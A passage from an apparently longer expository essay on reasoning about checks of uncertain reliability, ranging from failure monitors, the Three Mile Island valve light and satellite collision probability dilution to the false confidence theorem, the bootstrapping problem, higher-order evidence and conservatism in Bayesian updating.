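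Regular tests also limit how long a dead monitor can go unnoticed. Suppose a monitor dies at random once every 1,000 days on average, and the operator tests it every 100 days and replaces it at once if it is dead. A monitor that dies between tests stays dead for about 50 days on average, so the chance that it is dead on a given day is about 5%. Testing every 10 days cuts this to 0.5%. Three quiet readings then lower the probability of a service failure to 0.008%, compared with 0.07% when the monitor is tested every 100 days.

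A test covers only the parts of the monitor that it exercises. Pressing a button that lights the warning lamp shows that the bulb works, but the probe that should trigger the lamp may still be broken. The best test exposes the probe to the conditions it would meet in a real failure.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor's coolant. The coolant grew hotter and expanded, and a relief valve opened, as designed, to let off the pressure. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping.

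A light in the control room was supposed to indicate the valve's position, but according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), it showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed and "did not heed other indications". The news outlet BTW Media lists readings that conflicted with the light: the drain piping was hotter than normal, radiation was rising in the containment building, the building's sump was filling, and the coolant pressure was falling. The leak stopped only when operators closed a second valve downstream, about two hours and 22 minutes after the accident began.

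The light showed whether the control system had sent the command to close the valve, but the operators needed to know whether the valve had closed. Once the command was sent, the light looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck open, so its likelihood ratio for a stuck valve was exactly 1. If, for illustration, such valves stick open once in 50 times, the light should have left the probability of a stuck valve at 2%. If hot drain piping is ten times as likely when the valve is stuck, that reading alone raises the probability to 17%, and a second independent reading of the same strength raises it to 67%. The operators did have evidence of the valve's state, but it was spread across other instruments in a control room where, a shift supervisor testified, at least 52 alarms were always lit.

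A software log can have the same flaw as an indicator light wired to the command. When a program switches payments to the backup, a log entry that reads "switch command accepted" is evidence only about the command. To learn where payments are going, the program has to send one and see which service handles it. Like a dead monitor, the light and the log entry can give a reassuring reading whether or not all is well.

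### Satellites that look safer when the tracking is worse

Silence can also mislead when the instrument works and the agent knows exactly how noisy it is. Satellite operators watch for close approaches and move a satellite if a collision seems likely enough. They know each object's path only from tracking data that contains errors. The major centres, including those of NASA and the French and Japanese space agencies, calculate a probability of collision and compare it with a threshold, according to Hejduk and Snow's *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*. *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019) gives the typical threshold as 1 in 10,000.

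Let R be the combined radius of the two objects, so that they collide if their centres pass within R of each other. In the simplest case, the tracking error has a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ in both directions of the plane in which the objects pass. The usual calculation centres this distribution on the estimated miss and finds how much of it lies within R of a direct hit. If the estimated miss distance is zero, the result is

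P(collision) = 1 − exp(−R² / 2σ²)

The table takes R as 10 metres and adds a case in which the estimated miss is 100 metres.

| Tracking error σ | Estimated miss 0 m | Estimated miss 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 39% | effectively 0 |
| 100 m | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 1 km | 0.005% | 0.005% |

The first column shows *probability dilution*. The best estimate is a direct hit in every row, but as the data get worse, the calculated probability of a collision falls and the probability of safety rises from 61% to 99.995%. In the second column, the probability of a collision rises to a peak of about 0.37%, when σ is about 71 metres, and then falls. By the last row the two columns agree, because the tracking data have almost no influence on the answer.

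Hejduk and colleagues compare this to two cars in a large car park. If someone reports that the cars are at opposite ends, they are certainly not next to each other. If you know only that both are somewhere in the car park, they are probably not next to each other either, but only because any two particular cars rarely are.

With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, an operator whose σ exceeds about 707 metres will never move the satellite, because even an estimated direct hit leaves the probability below the threshold. With a smaller σ, the operator will still miss some direct hits. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman give an approximate formula for the share of direct hits that would exceed the threshold. For a 10-metre radius, the formula gives 98% when σ is 100 metres and 50% when σ is 500 metres. Using tracking records from 2021 to 2024, they estimated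 that decisions made a day in advance would have average detection rates of 71% for NASA's Terra satellite, 70% for the weather satellite NOAA 20 and 39% for the Fermi space telescope.

Elkantassi and Davison (2021) deny in *Space Oddity?* that dilution is a paradox. The objects will either collide or not, so with perfect knowledge the probability would be 1 or 0. The calculated probability is an estimate that approaches the correct value as the noise shrinks. However, they find that the estimate is biased towards safety, because random errors increase the observed miss distance more often than they reduce it. If two satellites are heading for a direct hit and σ is 100 metres, the estimated miss distance is 125 metres on average.

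### The false confidence theorem

The statisticians Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson argued that dilution is one case of a general weakness in probabilities used as degrees of belief. They called the weakness *false confidence*. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, restate their result. Let θ be the true state, X the data and Bel(A) the probability that the agent gives to a proposition A after seeing the data. If the agent's probability density has an upper limit for almost all data, then for every θ, and for every α and p between 0 and 1, there is a proposition A such that

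A is false, and P(Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ p

For any level of confidence, say 99%, and any frequency, say 95%, there is a false proposition to which the agent will give at least 99% probability in at least 95% of data sets.

To prove it, one draws a small region around the true state and lets A be the false proposition that the state lies outside that region. Because the density is limited, a small enough region gets almost no probability, so A gets almost all the probability. For example, if the satellites are on course for a direct hit and σ is 1 km, "the miss is more than 10 metres" is false, but it gets a probability of at least 99.995% whatever the data.

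The theorem guarantees that such a proposition exists, but the proposition may not matter to anyone. A commenter on *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have been nearly certain, with good reason, that the bullet would land outside that circle. *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024) also concedes that trivial cases are easy to find, since any false hypothesis that is large enough qualifies.

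The problem is more serious when someone has a practical reason to ask about the small region, as satellite operators do. Carmichael and Williams find that it gets worse when the quantity being estimated is a nonlinear function of several unknowns, such as a distance calculated from two coordinates. In one of their examples, an analyst estimates the product of two unknown limits from one observation of each. The true product is 10, but the range from 4 to 16 gets less than half the probability in essentially every simulated data set. An analyst who accepted whatever was more likely than not would almost always conclude that the product lay outside that range.

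### Confidence that need not add up to one

In ordinary probability, an agent that gives a collision 0.005% must give safety 99.995%. Balch, Martin and Ferson's remedy drops this requirement, so that an agent can have low confidence in both. Their condition is that, for every false proposition A,

P(Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≤ α

so the agent may be 95% confident of any particular falsehood in at most 5% of data sets. One way to satisfy it uses *confidence regions*, which are regions drawn by a method that captures the true state in a fixed share of cases. The agent is 95% confident of a proposition only if it holds throughout the 95% region.

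For the satellites, the 95% region is a circle of radius 2.45σ around the estimated miss. If σ is 1 km and the estimated miss is zero, the circle contains both collisions and safe passes, so the agent has no confidence in either. It could be 95% confident of safety only if the estimated miss exceeded about 2.46 km. If σ were 10 metres, an estimated miss of 35 metres would be enough. In practice, an operator would draw a region around each satellite and manoeuvre whenever the two overlap. If each region fails to contain its satellite 2.5% of the time, at most 5% of impending collisions go undetected.

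Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, offer a variant that does give a number for both collision and safety. Their confidence in a collision is the probability that objects passing at exactly the collision distance would produce an estimated miss distance at least as large as the observed one. They simulated objects that barely collide, with a combined radius of 2 and a true miss distance of 1.99. As the noise increased, the usual calculation gave increasingly high probabilities of safety, while their method gave more than 95% confidence in safety in only 5% of data sets. With σ at 2.5 and an observed miss distance of 5, the usual probability of a collision is about 5%, while their confidence in one is 22%.

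These methods require many manoeuvres. Hejduk and colleagues examined about 11,000 close approaches of twelve NASA spacecraft, concentrating on those with diluted probabilities. One day before the closest approach, the usual threshold called for 33 manoeuvres, and a simplified version of the overlap rule called for 335. Manoeuvres use up fuel, interrupt the satellite's work and sometimes go wrong, so NASA's analysts move a satellite only on positive evidence of danger. They label a low probability from good data "Safe" and one from poor data "No Conclusion", but leave the satellite where it is in both cases. They also point out that operators already accept about 95% of the collision risk, because it comes from debris too small to track. This argument is weaker than the one about the drawbacks of manoeuvres, since a risk that nobody can reduce has no bearing on whether a different one is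 worth reducing.

### The Bayesian reply

The LessWrong commenters defend the low probability of a collision. Space is large and satellites are small, so someone who knows nothing about the paths of two satellites should believe they are unlikely to collide. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's lottery numbers is right to expect not to win.

This reply holds if the prior is reasonable, but the prior implicit in the usual calculation is not. Elkantassi and Davison show that the formula treats every miss across an infinite plane as equally likely, which amounts to believing in advance that the objects will pass infinitely far apart. If the miss is instead equally likely to be anywhere within 1 km of a direct hit, 1 approach in 10,000 ends in a collision. An estimated direct hit then gives a collision probability of 39% when σ is 10 metres, 0.5% at 100 metres, 0.013% at 1 km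 and 0.010% at 10 km. Worse data return the agent to the base rate but no lower, just as a dead monitor does. With the infinite prior, the probability at 10 km is 0.00005%.

A realistic prior is hard to obtain. Morris and colleagues tried to fit one to the Hubble telescope's records and got such a poor match that they suspected an error in their implementation. Most recorded approaches have large estimated miss distances, so the records provide the least evidence about the very small ones that matter.

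Even with a perfect prior, the two sides would give different numbers because they answer different questions. A Bayesian wants to know what fraction of the approaches that produce data like these will end in a collision, while Balch and his colleagues want to know what fraction of the approaches that end in a collision would look safe beforehand. Both answers can be right, as with the payment service's check, where only 0.11% of quiet minutes contain a failure but 10% of failures produce a quiet minute. An operator who always forecast a 0.01% chance of collision would be calibrated, like the constant agent, but would miss every collision.

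Confusing the questions is just as harmful when it makes a collision seem too likely. When σ is 1 km and the estimated miss distance is zero, Cunen and colleagues' formula gives 100% confidence in a collision, although only about 1 in 8,000 such approaches would end in one. Treating that confidence as the chance of a collision would be base-rate neglect.

The Bayesian probability is the right one for deciding whether to move the satellite now, provided that the prior is sound. For that decision, it matters little whether a low probability comes from precise tracking or from none. The difference matters when the operator can still get more data. Another observation is unlikely to change anything if precise tracking shows a wide miss, but it might reveal a collision course if the tracking is poor. Hejduk and colleagues describe a method, due to the engineer Salvatore Alfano, that estimates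 how high the probability could go if the tracking error shrank and the estimated miss stayed the same. In one close approach from NASA's archive, the probability was about 7 in 10 million and could have risen to about 5 in 10,000, which is above the threshold. In another, it was about 6 in a billion and could have reached only 5 in a million. Both approaches looked safe, but only in the first could a smaller tracking error, with the same estimated miss, have justified a manoeuvre.

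## What should an agent believe when it does not know how reliable a check is?

In most of the examples so far, the agent knew its check's hit rate and false-alarm rate. In practice, an agent often has to learn these rates while relying on the check. Each reading is then evidence about both whether the service has failed and how reliable the monitor is.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, offer a simple model. A source is either fully reliable, in which case it always reports the truth, or a *randomizer*, whose reports have no connection with the truth. The agent doesn't know which. When the source reports directly on a condition such as a service failure, the model needs three numbers:

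- h is the prior probability of the condition.
- ρ is the agent's *trust*, the probability it gives to the source being reliable.
- a is the probability that a randomizer gives a positive report.

If the service has failed, an alarm has probability ρ + a(1 − ρ), because a reliable monitor is certain to raise one and a randomizer may. If the service is working, only a randomizer can raise an alarm, so the probability is a(1 − ρ). Bayes' rule then gives

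P(failure given alarm) = h(ρ + a(1 − ρ)) / (hρ + a(1 − ρ))

P(monitor reliable given alarm) = hρ / (hρ + a(1 − ρ))

Suppose the program installs a new monitor for the payment service. The service is down 1% of the time, the program is 80% sure that the monitor is reliable, and a randomizer would raise an alarm 30% of the time. The table covers 100,000 such cases, each with its own monitor.

| | Cases | With one alarm | With two alarms from the same monitor |
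|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, monitor reliable | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Failed, monitor random | 200 | 60 | 18 |
| Working, monitor reliable | 79,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Working, monitor random | 19,800 | 5,940 | 1,782 |
| Total | 100,000 | 6,800 | 2,600 |

After one alarm, the probability of a failure is 860 in 6,800, or about 13%. The probability that the monitor is reliable falls from 80% to 800 in 6,800, or about 12%, because a reliable monitor would almost never raise an alarm on a service that almost never fails. After a second alarm from the same monitor within the same minute, the probability of a failure is 818 in 2,600, or 31%. The probability that the monitor is reliable also rises to 31%, because a randomizer would probably not have raised two alarms in a row.

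If the second alarm comes from a different monitor of the same kind, the program can multiply the likelihood ratios. Each monitor has an average hit rate of 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 86% and an average false-alarm rate of 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, so each alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 14.3. Two alarms turn odds of 1 to 99 into about 2.1 to 1, a probability of 67%. The program's trust in the first monitor rises to 63%.

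The program's uncertainty about the monitor's quality makes no difference for a single alarm. A check with a known hit rate of 86% and a known false-alarm rate of 6% would also have raised the probability of a failure to 13%. The uncertainty matters from the second reading on, because all the readings depend on the same unknown fact about the monitor.

### When a second report helps less than expected

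A second alarm is usually stronger evidence if it comes from a different monitor, but Bovens and Hartmann prove that it is stronger from the same monitor whenever (1 − a)(1 − ρ) is greater than one half. This happens when the agent has little trust in the source (low ρ) and a randomizer would seldom give a positive report (low a). If ρ and a are both 20%, two alarms from one monitor raise the probability of a failure from 1% to 6.8%, while one alarm from each of two monitors raises it to 4.9%. A repeated alarm is good evidence that the monitor is not a randomizer, and when initial trust is this low, that evidence helps more than the independence of a second monitor would. Bovens and Hartmann present their result as an exception to the long-held view in philosophy of science that varied evidence supports a hypothesis better than repeated evidence of the same strength.

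A second alarm can even lower belief in a hypothesis, if it concerns a different consequence of that hypothesis. Suppose one monitor watches both payments and refunds, and the program gives a probability of 10% to a power fault at the provider. A fault would knock out each service with a probability of 50%, independently, and without a fault both would work. The monitor has a 50% chance of being reliable. Otherwise it is a randomizer, which raises an alarm about each service 90% of the time, independently. An alarm about payments raises the probability of a fault to 14.7%, but a further alarm about refunds lowers it to 12.7%. The second alarm is mainly evidence that the monitor is unreliable, because even with a fault, a reliable monitor would raise both alarms only 25% of the time, whereas a randomizer would do so 81% of the time.

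Claveau objects in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that the model treats every unreliable source as a randomizer. The objection matters because real instruments often fail by sticking. If 30% of faulty monitors are stuck on "alarm" and the rest are stuck on "quiet", the probability of a failure after one alarm is still 13%, but a hundred more alarms from the same monitor don't change it. With randomizers, the fifth alarm in a row would bring that probability to 94%. An agent that doesn't know how its monitor breaks should therefore put less weight on repetition than the model does, and should look for a second monitor sooner.

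The model also assumes that the monitor's reliability is independent of the state of the service. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) defends the same assumption for testimony with the example of someone who claims that vaccines cause autism, since the truth of the claim would hardly change that person's character. The assumption is less safe for machines, because a monitor that runs in the same data centre as the payment service may break when the service does. Suppose overall trust is still 80%, but only 20% of monitors are reliable during a failure. One alarm then raises the probability of a failure to only 7%.

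Dependence in the other direction can make a positive report support a hypothesis less, even when average trust in the instrument rises. Bovens and Hartmann describe an experimenter who doubts an instrument and consults an expert, whose theory supports the instrument but is also tied to the hypothesis under test. Suppose the hypothesis has a prior of 50%, the instrument has a 50% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable instrument gives positive reports at random 40% of the time. A positive report then raises the hypothesis to 78%. If the expert's theory puts trust in the instrument at 80% when the hypothesis is true and 30% when it is false, average trust rises to 55%, but the same report raises the hypothesis to only 76%. This is because the theory lowers trust when the hypothesis is false, which makes false positives more likely.

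### Learning reliability from known answers

The simplest way to learn about an instrument is to try it on cases whose answers the agent already knows. Bovens and Hartmann give the example of a technique for dating archaeological finds, which one can test on objects with dates carved into them. In the payment example, a reliable monitor always raises an alarm in a simulated failure, and a randomizer does so 30% of the time, so each alarm in a simulation multiplies the odds that the monitor is reliable by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If the program runs two simulated failures after its first real alarm and the monitor detects both, the probability that the monitor is reliable recovers from 12% to 60%, and the probability that the real alarm was correct rises from 13% to 60%.

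Comparing the instrument with another uncertain one is less dependable. Suppose the program still trusts its monitor at 80% and compares it with a second monitor that it trusts at 90%. In two separate minutes, both raise an alarm. Trust in the first monitor falls to 31% even though the two agree, because two real failures are so improbable that both monitors are more likely to be randomizers. Bovens and Hartmann find this effect whenever the reported events are improbable and the second instrument is doubtful.

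Real checks are seldom perfect or useless, so an agent will usually want to estimate a check's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Suppose the provider later confirms, for every minute, whether the service was down. The program can describe what it knows about each rate with a *beta distribution*, written Beta(α, β). This distribution spreads probability over all values from 0 to 1 and has a mean of α/(α + β). Under Beta(1, 1), every value is equally likely. For the hit rate, each minute of confirmed failure adds 1 to α if there was an alarm and 1 to β if there wasn't. The program updates the false-alarm rate the same way, using the minutes when the service was confirmed to be working. After 2,000 minutes, the record might look like this.

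| | Confirmed minutes | Alarms | Distribution | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 20 | 18 | Beta(19, 3) | 86.4% | 7.2 points |
| False-alarm rate | 1,980 | 198 | Beta(199, 1,783) | 10.0% | 0.7 points |

The estimates follow the formula (r + 1)/(n + 2), which Dawid's forecaster used for the frequency of an event. The program learns the hit rate much more slowly than the false-alarm rate because it sees few failures. For the next alarm, it can simply divide the estimated hit rate by the estimated false-alarm rate. This gives a likelihood ratio of 8.6 and a probability of failure of 8.0%, close to the true 8.3%.

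### What goes wrong when only alarms are followed up

All this depends on also learning whether failures occurred in the minutes without an alarm, and operators tend to investigate only the alarms. In 100,000 minutes, the original check raises 900 alarms during failures and 9,900 false ones, and it misses 100 failures. If nobody investigates the quiet minutes, those 100 failures go unrecorded, and the program will estimate the hit rate at 901/902, or 99.9%, instead of 90%. More data collected this way will make the program more confident in the wrong figure. A check that missed half of all failures would get almost the same estimate.

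When the check is quiet, the program's estimate of the probability of failure is about 0.001%, but the true figure is 0.11%. The record still gives the correct 8.3% after an alarm, because that figure depends only on how many alarms were real. An operator who only has to decide how to respond to alarms may therefore never notice the error.

Epidemiologists call this *verification bias*. It also occurs when doctors give a definitive examination only to patients who test positive. The remedy is to investigate a random sample of quiet readings. If the operator checks one quiet minute in ten, they will find about 10 missed failures. Multiplying by ten gives an estimated total of 100 missed failures, which lowers the estimated hit rate to 90%. The operator can also find misses by simulating failures.

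### Recording how much evidence there is

A program that has seen 100 alarms in 200 confirmed failures will estimate a hit rate of 50%, and so will a program that has seen no failures at all. *Subjective logic*, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, keeps the two apart. It represents an agent's view of a proposition as an *opinion* made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, together with a base rate that applies when there is no evidence. With r favourable and s unfavourable observations, the usual conversion is:

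- belief = r/(r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

For 18 hits and 2 misses, the belief is 0.82, the disbelief is 0.09 and the uncertainty is 0.09. The probability to use for a single case is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. With a base rate of 50%, that is 86.4%, the same as the mean of Beta(19, 3). Opinions and beta distributions carry the same information, so for one monitor the agent can use whichever is more convenient.

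Subjective logic becomes more useful when information passes through several sources. If the program gets its opinion of the monitor from another program that it trusts at 80%, it multiplies belief and disbelief by 0.8 and adds the amount removed to uncertainty, which rises from 0.09 to 0.27. This step, called discounting, leaves the trust at 80%, even though an improbable report should sometimes lower it, as the first alarm from the new monitor showed.

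### When nobody confirms the outcome

Often the agent never learns what the true state was, but it can still learn something about the source by comparing each report with what it already believed. The philosopher Erik Olsson proposed a model of this kind, which Merdes and colleagues compare with Bovens and Hartmann's. Olsson's agent assigns a probability distribution over every possible degree of reliability, from a source that is always right to one that is always wrong.

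Suppose a program's trust in a monitor follows Beta(4, 1), so that it expects 80% of reports to be true. The monitor raises an alarm about a service that is down 1% of the time. The alarm has a 3.9% chance of being true, so the program adds 0.039 of a success and 0.961 of a failure to the monitor's record, which lowers the monitor's expected reliability from 80% to 67%.

Merdes and colleagues point out that applications of Olsson's model have treated repeated reports from one source as if they were independent. After each report, the agent updates its belief about the service and its trust in the monitor, but stores them separately and loses the connection between them. In this example, four alarms in the same minute raise the probability of a failure to 11% but lower the monitor's expected reliability to below 50%. The agent then counts a fifth alarm as evidence that the service is working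 and lowers the probability of a failure to 10%. An agent that kept track of the connection would have reached 36% after five alarms, because it would have taken into account that if the service has failed, the monitor has been right five times.

People seem to revise their trust roughly as they should according to these models. When participants in an experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch heard a source support an unlikely hypothesis, they at first thought the source less reliable, as Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts.

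### Testing a gauge against its own readings

An agent should not build up a check's record by using the check to confirm its own readings. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who has no information about whether her fuel gauge works. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was correct. She does the same every day, and after ten days she has a record of ten correct readings, from which she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

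Philosophers call Roxanne's procedure *bootstrapping*. Nearly everyone agrees that she has learned nothing about the gauge, but it is hard to say which step was the mistake. The example was meant as an objection to *reliabilism*. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* gives a basic version of that view, in which a belief is justified if it comes from a highly reliable process and the believer has no reason to doubt it. If the gauge is in fact reliable, Roxanne's belief about the tank is justified by this standard. So is her belief about what the gauge reads, and the remaining steps are simple logic and generalisation from a record.

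Stewart Cohen raised a related difficulty, the *problem of easy knowledge*, which arises even without a track record. A table looks red, so you conclude that it is red. If it is red, it is not a white table under red light, so you conclude that too, although you have not looked at the lamp.

For a Bayesian, Roxanne's comparisons are no evidence that the gauge is accurate, because she would have recorded "correct" on all ten days whether it was accurate or random. Each comparison therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do all ten together. An agent that made the same mistake in the previous example, by believing the alarm and counting it as a success, would raise the monitor's expected reliability from 80% to 83% instead of lowering it to 67%.

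The same reasoning applies to the table. Suppose 10% of tables are red and 0.1% are white but under red light. Both kinds look red, and no others do. Once the table looks red, the probability that it is red rises from 10% to 99%. But the probability that it is white under red light also rises, from 0.1% to 1%. The table's appearance can't justify ruling out the red light, because it makes the red light more likely.

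An agent can learn about a gauge from unconfirmed readings if it has something else to compare them with. A quiet reading from the new monitor agrees with the base rate, which the program knows from elsewhere. A reliable monitor is quiet in 99% of minutes and a randomizer in 70%, so ten quiet readings in unrelated minutes raise the program's trust in the monitor from 80% to 99%. The readings are evidence only against faults that cause random alarms, since a dead monitor would also have been quiet.

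### Replies to the bootstrapping problem

Michael Titelbaum calls a procedure like Roxanne's a *no-lose investigation*, one that can support a claim but has no possible outcome that counts against it. He argues that no acceptable theory of justification should allow one. Jonathan Weisberg thinks the fault lies in the structure of the argument. Roxanne starts from ten gauge readings, infers ten facts about the tank, and uses these facts to infer that the gauge is reliable. Under Weisberg's *No Feedback* rule, roughly, intermediate conclusions can't give a further conclusion more support than the original premises gave it. So if the ten readings alone don't make it probable that the gauge is reliable, inferring facts about the tank from them doesn't make it probable either.

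In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) argue that Weisberg rejects too much. They think some modest restrictions, drawn from an older debate in the philosophy of science, are enough to block Roxanne's argument while still allowing respectable uses of this kind of reasoning. Some of those uses seem worth keeping. Suppose Roxanne knows that her daily drive uses a quarter of a tank. If the gauge reads "full" on Monday, she can predict readings of three-quarters, a half and a quarter on the next three days. A gauge that pointed at random to one of five marks would match all three predictions once in 125 times. If she began 50% confident that the gauge was accurate rather than random, three matches would raise her confidence to 99%. She is using the gauge to test itself, but the test could have failed. A gauge that always read slightly too high would still pass.

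Becker (2013), in *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge*, defends reliabilism by arguing that the objection depends on too crude an understanding of "reliable", and that a better one removes the problem. Any reliabilist who replies this way has to explain why the gauge's accuracy supports Roxanne's belief about the tank but not her belief about the gauge.

Requiring an agent to know that a source is reliable before it learns anything from that source would stop all easy knowledge, but it raises a problem that Cohen (2010) describes in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*. Perception seems unable to justify beliefs unless we are already justified in thinking it reliable, and we seem able to find out that it is reliable only by using it. If both are true, perception justifies nothing. Cohen's solution is to allow some justification for trusting perception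 that does not come from experience.

*Dogmatists* reject the first of the two claims. They hold that a perceptual experience can justify a belief directly, without any prior belief about reliability. *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) develops a solution they can use. The red table calculation poses some difficulty for this position, because it shows that the agent must already have thought red light was unlikely. A dogmatist can accept this but deny that the agent needed an argument for thinking so.

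A Bayesian agent faces a form of the same question, because it must start with some value of ρ and cannot get that value from the source's reports. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither of the two models they examine solves the basic bootstrapping problem. For a fuel gauge, the agent can find out how often fuel gauges fail, but there is no comparable record for perception as a whole.

### Evidence about one's own reliability

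An agent's own judgement is also a kind of check that can be wrong. Evidence about how well one has reasoned, rather than about the matter itself, is called *higher-order evidence*. For example, a doctor who has just made a diagnosis has higher-order evidence if she remembers that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. As Dawid's theorem showed, the laws of probability alone do not require her to doubt herself.

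Roush proposes a rule for such cases. Let x be an agent's confidence in a proposition q, and let y be the objective probability that q is true when the agent has that confidence, as read from its calibration curve. Then:

P(q, given that the agent's confidence is x and its curve gives y at x) = y

The agent should replace x with y. The alarmist agent, for example, should say 8.3% after an alarm instead of 90%, while an underconfident agent should raise its confidence. This rule assumes that an agent's confidences should obey the laws of probability and that they should match whatever the agent takes the objective probabilities to be. The second assumption goes beyond the laws of probability, and it lets the agent use a track record to correct its confidences.

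Usually the agent doesn't know its curve. Roush's example is a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to fly fifty miles further than planned and is 99% sure of it. She then notices that she is at 10,500 feet. Above 10,000 feet, a lack of oxygen can impair thinking without the person noticing. Suppose this leaves a 50% chance that her confidence is reliable. If it is not, she has no idea in which direction she has erred, so Roush takes the average of all possible probabilities, which is 50%. Her new confidence is

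0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 50% = 74.5%

If the chance that she is unreliable were 70%, her confidence would be 65%. If she had started at 70% confidence with a 50% chance of being unreliable, her confidence would fall only to 60%.

The correction can change what she should do. If running out of fuel would be 20 times as bad as an unnecessary diversion, she should divert once the risk exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%. The correction raises her estimate of that risk from 1% to 25.5%. The second 50% in the formula is the weakest part of the example because it reflects ignorance, not measurement. If impaired pilots usually overestimate their fuel, so that only 20% of such calculations turn out right, her confidence should fall to 59.5%.

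The philosopher Roger White examines the idea behind such corrections by comparing thinkers with thermometers. Someone who reads a thermometer considers how often such instruments are right and sets her confidence accordingly. If a thinker's conclusions are also the output of a fallible instrument, it seems she should treat them the same way. In Roush's rule, the figure to use is y, which, unlike a hit rate, already includes the base rate.

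### Which record, and what happens to the evidence?

To apply the rule, an agent has to choose which past judgements to count. This is the *reference class* problem. Suppose the tired doctor has been right in 900 of 1,000 diagnoses overall, but in only two of the three she made after a sleepless night. The full record gives a precise estimate, but mostly of her accuracy when rested. The three diagnoses match her present condition, but they are too few for a precise estimate. Starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior, they give 60% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

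Roush accepts that no one could have enough evidence to be certain of one person's calibration curve for one proposition in one set of circumstances. She therefore averages over the possible curves, weighting each by its probability. The doctor could do this by using her overall record as a starting point for her record when sleepless. If she begins with the equivalent of nine correct diagnoses and one mistake, the three sleepless cases bring her to 11 out of 13, or 85%. If she gave the overall record the weight of a hundred cases, she would end at 89%. She now has to choose how much weight to give the overall record instead of choosing a reference class. This is an improvement, because she can use evidence about how much sleep loss affects other doctors, but that evidence doesn't fully determine the weight.

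Another objection is that the rule makes an agent ignore its original evidence. Suppose the pilot was not impaired and did the sum correctly. Her fuel reading and distance then strongly support her conclusion, but under the rule she should be only 74.5% sure of it. Someone using a thermometer has only its reading, but the pilot also has the figures behind her conclusion, so it seems wrong for her to treat that conclusion like a thermometer reading.

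Roush replies that the original evidence still counts because it determines x. The pilot's calculation put her at 99%, and weaker evidence that she had enough fuel would have put her at a different point on the curve, with a different correction. Evidence about reliability also does not always override the original evidence. In another of Roush's examples, you and a friend split a restaurant bill, and he announces that you each owe $500. He is generally as good at arithmetic as you are, but the amount is absurd for this restaurant, so you should conclude that he is wrong and keep your own answer.

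This reply answers the charge that the evidence plays no part, but x reduces the evidence to a single number. Two pilots who are both 99% sure get the same correction, even if one did a simple subtraction and the other a long calculation in her head. Roush's framework can address this by using separate curves for easy and hard sums, but that brings back the problem of the reference class. An agent that could be sure of weighing its evidence perfectly would not need the curve, but the pilot does, because she can't tell from her evidence whether she has understood it.

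The correction also applies only once. If the pilot kept putting the result back into the formula, her confidence would fall from 74.5% to 62%, then 56%, and end up near 50%, even though she had learned nothing new. Her curve describes the confidence she reached by calculating at altitude, and she got 74.5% by correcting that confidence.

The pilot can learn something new by radioing her figures to a controller on the ground. If the controller's independent calculation gives the right answer 95% of the time, whichever answer is right, agreement multiplies her odds of being right by 19 and raises her confidence from 74.5% to 98%. The original evidence then has its full effect on her belief, because someone whose oxygen supply is not in doubt has worked through it.

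## Do people react correctly to weak and strong signals?

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and his students began to compare people's beliefs with the answers from Bayes' rule. In a typical task, one bookbag holds 700 red poker chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets eight red and four blue. The participant then estimates how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

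Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, leaving a factor of (7/3)⁴, or about 30, and a probability of 97%. Most people answered about 70%, which would be right after a single red chip. Edwards concluded in 1968 that people revise their opinions in an orderly way and in the right direction, but by too little. Psychologists call this *conservatism*. Misreading evidence to fit an earlier belief is a different error, which can move someone in the wrong direction.

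Later experiments mostly agree with Edwards. In a review of the literature, *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, Benjamin (2018) found surprisingly strong evidence that people infer too little from signals, even from small samples. He also found that they give too little weight to their priors. When a condition is rare, the first error makes their estimate after an alarm too low, and the second makes it too high. Suppose someone treats the payment service's alarm as if its likelihood ratio were 5 instead of 9, and the prior odds as 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 99. Their answer is 33%, four times the correct 8.3%, even though they inferred too little from the alarm. Many experiments therefore start from equal odds to measure the reaction to the evidence alone.

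### Striking evidence and weighty evidence

In 1992 the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed that people attend more to the *strength* of evidence, or how striking it is, than to its *weight*, or how reliable it is. In a sample of chips, the strength is the proportion that are red, and the weight depends on the number of chips.

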